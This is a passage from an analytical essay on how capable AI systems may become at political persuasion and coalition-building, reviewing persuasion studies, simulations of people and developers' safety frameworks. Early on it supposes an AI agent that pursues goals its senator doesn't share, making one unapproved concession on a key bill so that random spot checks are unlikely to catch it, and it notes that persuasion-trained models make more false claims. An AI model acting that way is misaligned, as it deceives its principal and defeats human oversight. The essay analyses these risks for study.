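Standing borrowed from a politician also disappears when that politician loses it. The lobbyists' revenue fell as soon as their senators left, and Diella would probably lose its title if Rama lost an election. An AI company has some protection that a former staffer lacks, because the same model could serve a hundred senators and the company would lose little when one retired. Few of the lobbyists in the study had worked for more than one member. But senators are often rivals, and one who suspected that her AI was also negotiating for the other side would stop telling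 it what she was willing to accept.

Sceptics reply that a senator who lends her standing to an AI keeps some control. She can refuse to sign a letter, leave a meeting or switch to another company's AI, and she has good reason to be careful because any broken promise will damage her reputation. An AI pursuing a goal she didn't share would have to persuade her first. Her colleagues would also still be dealing with her, and might agree to something with her in a corridor without her AI finding out.

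How much control she keeps depends on how much she checks. Suppose her AI sends 300 messages a day in her name and she has time to read 30 of them, chosen at random. If one message offers a concession she would never have approved, she has a 10% chance of seeing it. If the AI sends 30 such messages over several weeks, the chance that she sees at least one rises to about 96%. Spot checks would therefore be good at catching regular misuse of her name but would probably miss an AI that misused it once, on the bill that mattered most to its goals.

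Even this assumes that she would recognise a bad message. A politician who has come to rely on an AI's advice might ask it to explain the concession and accept its answer. She would still have her office, vote and friendships, and could overrule the AI at any time, but she would need to know when to do so.

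## How quickly the remaining gaps might close

Standing usually takes years to earn, but an AI's skill could improve much faster. How fast depends largely on what it can learn from.

### Feedback in politics

AI has improved quickly at mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to use the methods that worked. A program can score a piece of code in seconds, and the model can then try again.

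Politics gives much worse feedback. A whip who has 300 conversations about a pensions bill and narrowly loses can't tell which one went wrong, just as a losing campaign manager can't tell what lost the election. The whip's opponents also know her methods now. If she had won, she might not have found out for another five years that one of her concessions had split the party. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in training AI persuaders, where a score for the final outcome gives little information about which moves in a conversation produced it.

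There are also too few cases to learn from. Suppose a new way of approaching legislators raises the chance of persuading each one from 50% to 55%. Someone would have to try each approach about 1,600 times to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. A popular chatbot has that many conversations within minutes, but a whip has only a few undecided members to approach on any one bill.

Human operators learn from the same poor feedback, though, and some become very good. Lyndon Johnson led his party in the Senate after four years there. People pick up small signs during a conversation, such as a pause before an answer, and they learn from other people's stories. Language models have read far more political memoirs and biographies than any whip. So slow feedback doesn't show that AI must stay below the level of the best humans. It is a bigger obstacle to going far beyond that level, because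 the system would have no examples of such skill to imitate and would have to discover what works.

### Quicker substitutes

Developers could train an AI on an outcome that is faster to measure than a political career, most obviously how much people's opinions change during a conversation. But in the experiments with expert persuaders, only about 15% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained five to ten months later. A system trained on the immediate change might get better mainly at producing changes that don't last.

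An AI assistant could get richer feedback from ordinary office work than from the final vote. If it drafts a lobbyist's emails, it can see who replies, who agrees to a meeting and who asks for a change to the text, usually within days. However, developers would need permission to train on these messages, and the offices whose messages would be most useful have the most reason to refuse.

AI systems can practise on simulated people without needing anyone's permission. One model plays the senator while another practises on it thousands of times, and no real opponent learns anything. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to persuade another Llama model. The trained model also became better at persuading models from two other families, so it had not just learned its practice partner's weaknesses. It was still less persuasive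 than the leading models of the time.

Liu and colleagues went further and scored every message. After each turn, they asked the simulated listener three questions about the conversation and read the answers from its internal probabilities. The persuader could then learn which message had helped, even if the conversation failed. Nobody can read a real committee chair's thoughts this way, so the method's value depends on how closely the simulated chair resembles the real one. AI systems that practise only on each other may learn to behave unlike humans, like the Diplomacy program that was superhuman in two-player games but did badly with human allies.

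### How well simulated people predict real ones

AI simulations of people predict many average results well. In one test, GPT-4 imitated representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments with 119,330 real participants. Its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies made public after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 exaggerated the size of the effects, but that matters little when choosing between arguments, because doubling every effect doesn't change their ranking.

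Political operators need to know who responds to what, and simulations are worse at predicting that than at predicting average effects. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which an effect depends on the person or the situation. An argument that wins over a senator from a farming state may annoy one from a more urban state, and an AI trained on a simulation that misses this difference would learn to treat them alike.

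A simulation can also copy a particular person. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) reports that simulations based on two-hour interviews and surveys match the person's answers to a standard American social survey 72.8% of the time. People asked again after two weeks match their own answers only 79.5% of the time, so the simulations do about 92% as well. However, a senator is unlikely to give two hours to a rival's AI. Relationships are also harder to predict than opinions. In speed-dating research the paper cites, the largest share of the variation in attraction was specific to the two people involved, and researchers couldn't predict it from questionnaires filled in beforehand. If political friendships are similar, practising on a copy of a senator may not prepare an AI for meeting her.

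The most serious warning comes from *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026). Li and Ji had three small models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries who took part in an experiment on 11 ways of communicating about climate change. The simulated answers were nearly as close to the real ones as those from standard statistical methods fitted to the data. But the models misjudged the average effects of the messages by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice as much as the statistical methods did.

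When Li and Ji gave the models examples of answers from similar people, the simulated voters' individual answers became more accurate, but the models' estimates of the messages' effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. A developer who checked only the individual answers would usually have chosen the version that was worse at estimating those effects.

The errors were largest for actions. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action (0.11). In one model's simulation the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the model reasoned from a psychological theory. An AI that practised on these simulated people might learn that changing a legislator's mind is almost the same as getting her vote. The three models were small and old, so current ones may do better, but somebody would have to check them against real behaviour.

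More human data can improve simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies left out of the training data, the best model matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better. This is mostly a gain in realism, however, and Li and Ji found that realism is a poor guide to whether a model can predict what will change people's minds.

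### What makes an AI more persuasive

The largest study of how AI persuasion improves is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model's size, post-training, instructions and knowledge of the participant to estimate how much each affected persuasion.

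| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) | Effect before the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, developers' finished models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | 0.3 (could be zero) | 7.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
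| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The open models are ones that anybody can download and train further.

The estimate for computing power is logarithmic, with each tenfold increase adding 1.59 points. If a leading model in 2025 had an effect of 10.6 points, a model trained with ten times as much computing power would have an effect of 12.2 points, and one trained with a hundred times as much would have an effect of 13.8. Doubling the effect to 21.2 points would take about 4.6 million times the computing power. No developer could buy that much soon, so on this estimate more computing power alone will not produce superpersuasion, even if the term only means an effect twice as large.

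The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.1 points for a tenfold increase, and the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion among models with the developers' own post-training. Size seems to matter even less for single messages, which give a more capable model fewer chances to use what it knows than a conversation does. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) found that the best models wrote messages barely more persuasive than those of models a tenth of their size or smaller. Once a model could write coherently and stay on the subject, extra size added little.

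Post-training had larger effects. The researchers trained a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion, on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model rated highest. This directly tests learning from quick feedback, and it worked well on weaker models, making a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes a co-author who stresses that such models are widely available, so a campaign wouldn't need a leading developer's permission to build a strong persuader.

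The gain was much smaller for models that already had extensive post-training, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to help much. Hackenburg and colleagues think a reward model that could also choose between strategies would do better. Still, using tens of thousands of scored conversations did not make a good AI persuader overwhelmingly persuasive.

OpenAI made a bigger improvement. Its March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two were the same size. By the formula above, getting that gain from size alone would take about 160 times the computing power. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, or whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive. But the comparison shows that persuasiveness can rise this much between two versions of a product without a new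 generation of hardware.

Instructions mattered about as much as the reward model. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use, moral reframing (putting the case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening and exchanging personal stories), did worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The advantage of facts may not carry over from one model to the next, since Chen and colleagues found that an instruction to use information nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect.

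Personal information made the models less than one point more persuasive, however the researchers used it. They gave the models a participant's starting opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. This suggests that an AI won't become much more persuasive just by collecting the sort of data that campaigns already buy. The kind of private information Johnson gathered might help more, but the experiments didn't test it.

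Combining the most persuasive conditions gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, the AI's effect was about 13 points. The issues, instructions and conversations were different, so the lower figure doesn't mean AI got worse. Progress is hard to measure when researchers change the test each time.

### Persuasion and accuracy

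The same changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Across all conversations, 81% of the models' checkable claims were rated accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use information and 78% under other instructions. The reward model reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while training on successful conversations raised it by about 5 without making the models reliably more persuasive. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

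The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When told to make things up, a large Llama model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model making many claims runs out of facts it can state accurately. If so, a better-informed model might be able to make as many claims without the errors.

Until then, training on immediate opinion change could teach an AI bad political habits. If training rewarded only changing someone's mind during a conversation, it would not discourage false claims that damage trust in the AI later.

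### Does general progress help?

AI might become better at politics without any political training, as a side effect of becoming more capable in general. Language models' high scores on tests of emotional intelligence offer some support for this view. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five standard tests, and the models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the human comparison groups. However, the tests mostly describe a situation and offer a choice of answers. A model can do well on them by working out what an angry colleague probably feels, but a party whip has to notice when a colleague who sounds cheerful is angry.

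Newer models are also somewhat better at predicting what people will do. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of experiments and asked them to forecast the results. For 21 papers released since May 2026, the average squared error was 0.030 for GPT-5.1 and 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.040 for always guessing no effect. Most of the improvement came between GPT-5.1 and the next models tested. The differences among the newer models were small and not always statistically significant.

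The median error for GPT-6 Astra was 0.053 standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary between people. If support for a policy had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be an error of about 1.3 points. An AI this accurate could tell a strong argument from a useless one, but it could not always choose between two good ones, because the gap can be smaller than the error. In the *Science* experiments, the best instruction beat the second best by only 0.9 points. Vivalt's questions were about economic programmes and average effects, so they are weak evidence of how well an AI could read one legislator. No humans answered the same questions for comparison.

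Google DeepMind has found that an AI's ability to influence people can vary by subject. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the US and India, in which researchers told an AI to manipulate people's choices about subjects such as investments and food supplements. Success on one subject did not predict success on another, and the AI was least effective on health. We therefore shouldn't assume that an AI that debates well will also be good at building coalitions.

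The ability to work autonomously for longer should matter more in politics than in persuasion experiments. Getting a bill passed takes months of following up on promises, which a chatbot that answers one message at a time can't do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked on a shared project for days, but they had a fixed target and didn't need anyone's consent. An agent managing a bill would have to know when to leave a senator alone for three weeks. Programmers can check an agent's work at each stage, but nobody would know whether that decision was right until the vote.

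Better memory would help with some of this. An AI could store every promise that every member had made, which no whip can do, but it would also have to know which promises still held after an election or a quarrel. In the month-long trial of attachment, remembering earlier conversations made no detectable difference to how much people liked the AI, but memory has other uses. If an AI saved a committee chair's bill last spring, she may care a great deal whether it remembers the favour she promised in return.

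Adding voice and video could help or hurt AI systems. A system that can hear a hesitation or see a frown has more information about how the listener is reacting, and a pleasant voice may win trust. But speaking aloud would remove much of the advantage AI gets from writing quickly. King says that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and agents next. Until somebody compares such systems with skilled humans in live conversation, their effect on the gap is mostly a guess.

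### Forecasts

*AI 2027* has the most specific timetable. During 2027, its AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks, including politics. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, which would mean anything from ten weeks to five years. They warned from the start that their forecast was much less certain after 2026, and they have since revised their dates.

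The timetable relies on AI speeding up AI research. If research went 100 times faster, a year's progress would take less than four days. But some research needed for political skill has to wait for people. Checking whether voters still agree after six months takes six months, however fast the researchers work. Kokotajlo and colleagues count the time that experiments take when they estimate the speed-up, and they expect faster research to reach diminishing returns sooner. Political skill could therefore arrive later than the rest of their forecast, even if they are right about programming. The main reason for doubt is that a sufficiently intelligent system might learn how to handle people from what humans have already written, without running many new experiments.

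Some people expect AI's skill at persuasion to lag well behind its skill at mathematics and programming, because evolution has made humans good at persuading each other. They accept that reinforcement learning could improve AI persuasion, but think the feedback would be slow. They also point out that AI has done best in structured settings, such as written legal arguments, which reward knowledge more than the charm of a cult leader.

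The evolutionary argument is strongest for skills that people use face to face. It is weaker for long written arguments, roughly the area where AI has beaten the experts, because no human evolved the ability to recall facts about any policy and type them out in a second. Human brains also tire and hold one conversation at a time, so even a skill that evolved over a very long time may be far from the best possible.

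Sam Altman's prediction and the evolutionary argument could both be right, though they seem opposed. Altman compared persuasion with general intelligence, while the evolutionary argument compares it with mathematics, so AI could surpass humans first at mathematics, then at persuasion, and only later at everything else. Krywko (2025), in *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*, recalls that Altman's prediction raised fears about elections and contrasts it with the modest results in *Science*. The 2026 victory over debaters is little guide to when an AI will be able to hold a coalition together, because feedback on that skill is slower and researchers have hardly begun to measure it.

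### What developers measure and restrict

Developers' own rules affect how fast the remaining gaps close and how much the public hears about it. OpenAI once tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk. The other three in the first version of its Preparedness Framework were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The new version tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion by setting rules for its models' behaviour, restricting the use of its products for campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse.

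Outside experts disagreed about the decision. One safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that it was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and the danger is vaguer than that of a biological weapon. Another called it a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category, which the framework uses for risks that don't yet qualify for tracking.

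The criteria fit sudden disasters better than gradual influence. In the story of the politician and his AI adviser, nothing severe happens on any one day, and each step looks like ordinary advice. By the time anyone could measure the harm, the politician may no longer want to. But OpenAI is right that a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it.

Google moved in the other direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model could do severe damage without extra safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that it covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April,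 still includes the threshold, alongside those for cyberattacks and weapons. Google tests new models for signs that they are approaching the threshold, which King calls "exploratory", and used the methods King describes on Gemini 3 Pro.

Much political skill falls outside Google's threshold. King distinguishes manipulation, which exploits people's weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices, from persuasion that uses facts to help them choose in their own interest. An AI that honestly brokered trades between legislators would be acceptable under this distinction, however much power it gained from the trades. This is a sensible way to protect users, but a model could become an excellent political operator without reaching the threshold.

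Google's framework also requires safeguards against misuse before the company releases a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, but not before it uses the model internally. Separate rules on AI research and misalignment cover risky internal use, but they are based on a model's research ability, stealth and awareness of its situation. A company's executives and overseers would be the first to deal with its most persuasive model, as they are in *AI 2027*.

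Restrictions on campaigning and lobbying probably slow progress a little, because they deprive developers of conversations with real political results. Progress continues because developers still reward models for answers that users like, and the jump between the two versions of GPT-4o shows how much ordinary product changes can add. Other groups can also train open models for persuasion, possibly with no restrictions.

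The effect on public knowledge may be larger. A developer that tracks a risk has to test for it and usually publishes something about the result. Otherwise, the public depends on outside researchers, who can generally test only released models and may need a year to recruit participants, run the experiment and publish. The leading models in the *Science* study were from May 2025 or earlier, and the paper came out that December. If a new post-training method made an unreleased model much more persuasive, its developer could know months before anyone else, or could fail to notice because it had stopped testing for persuasion.
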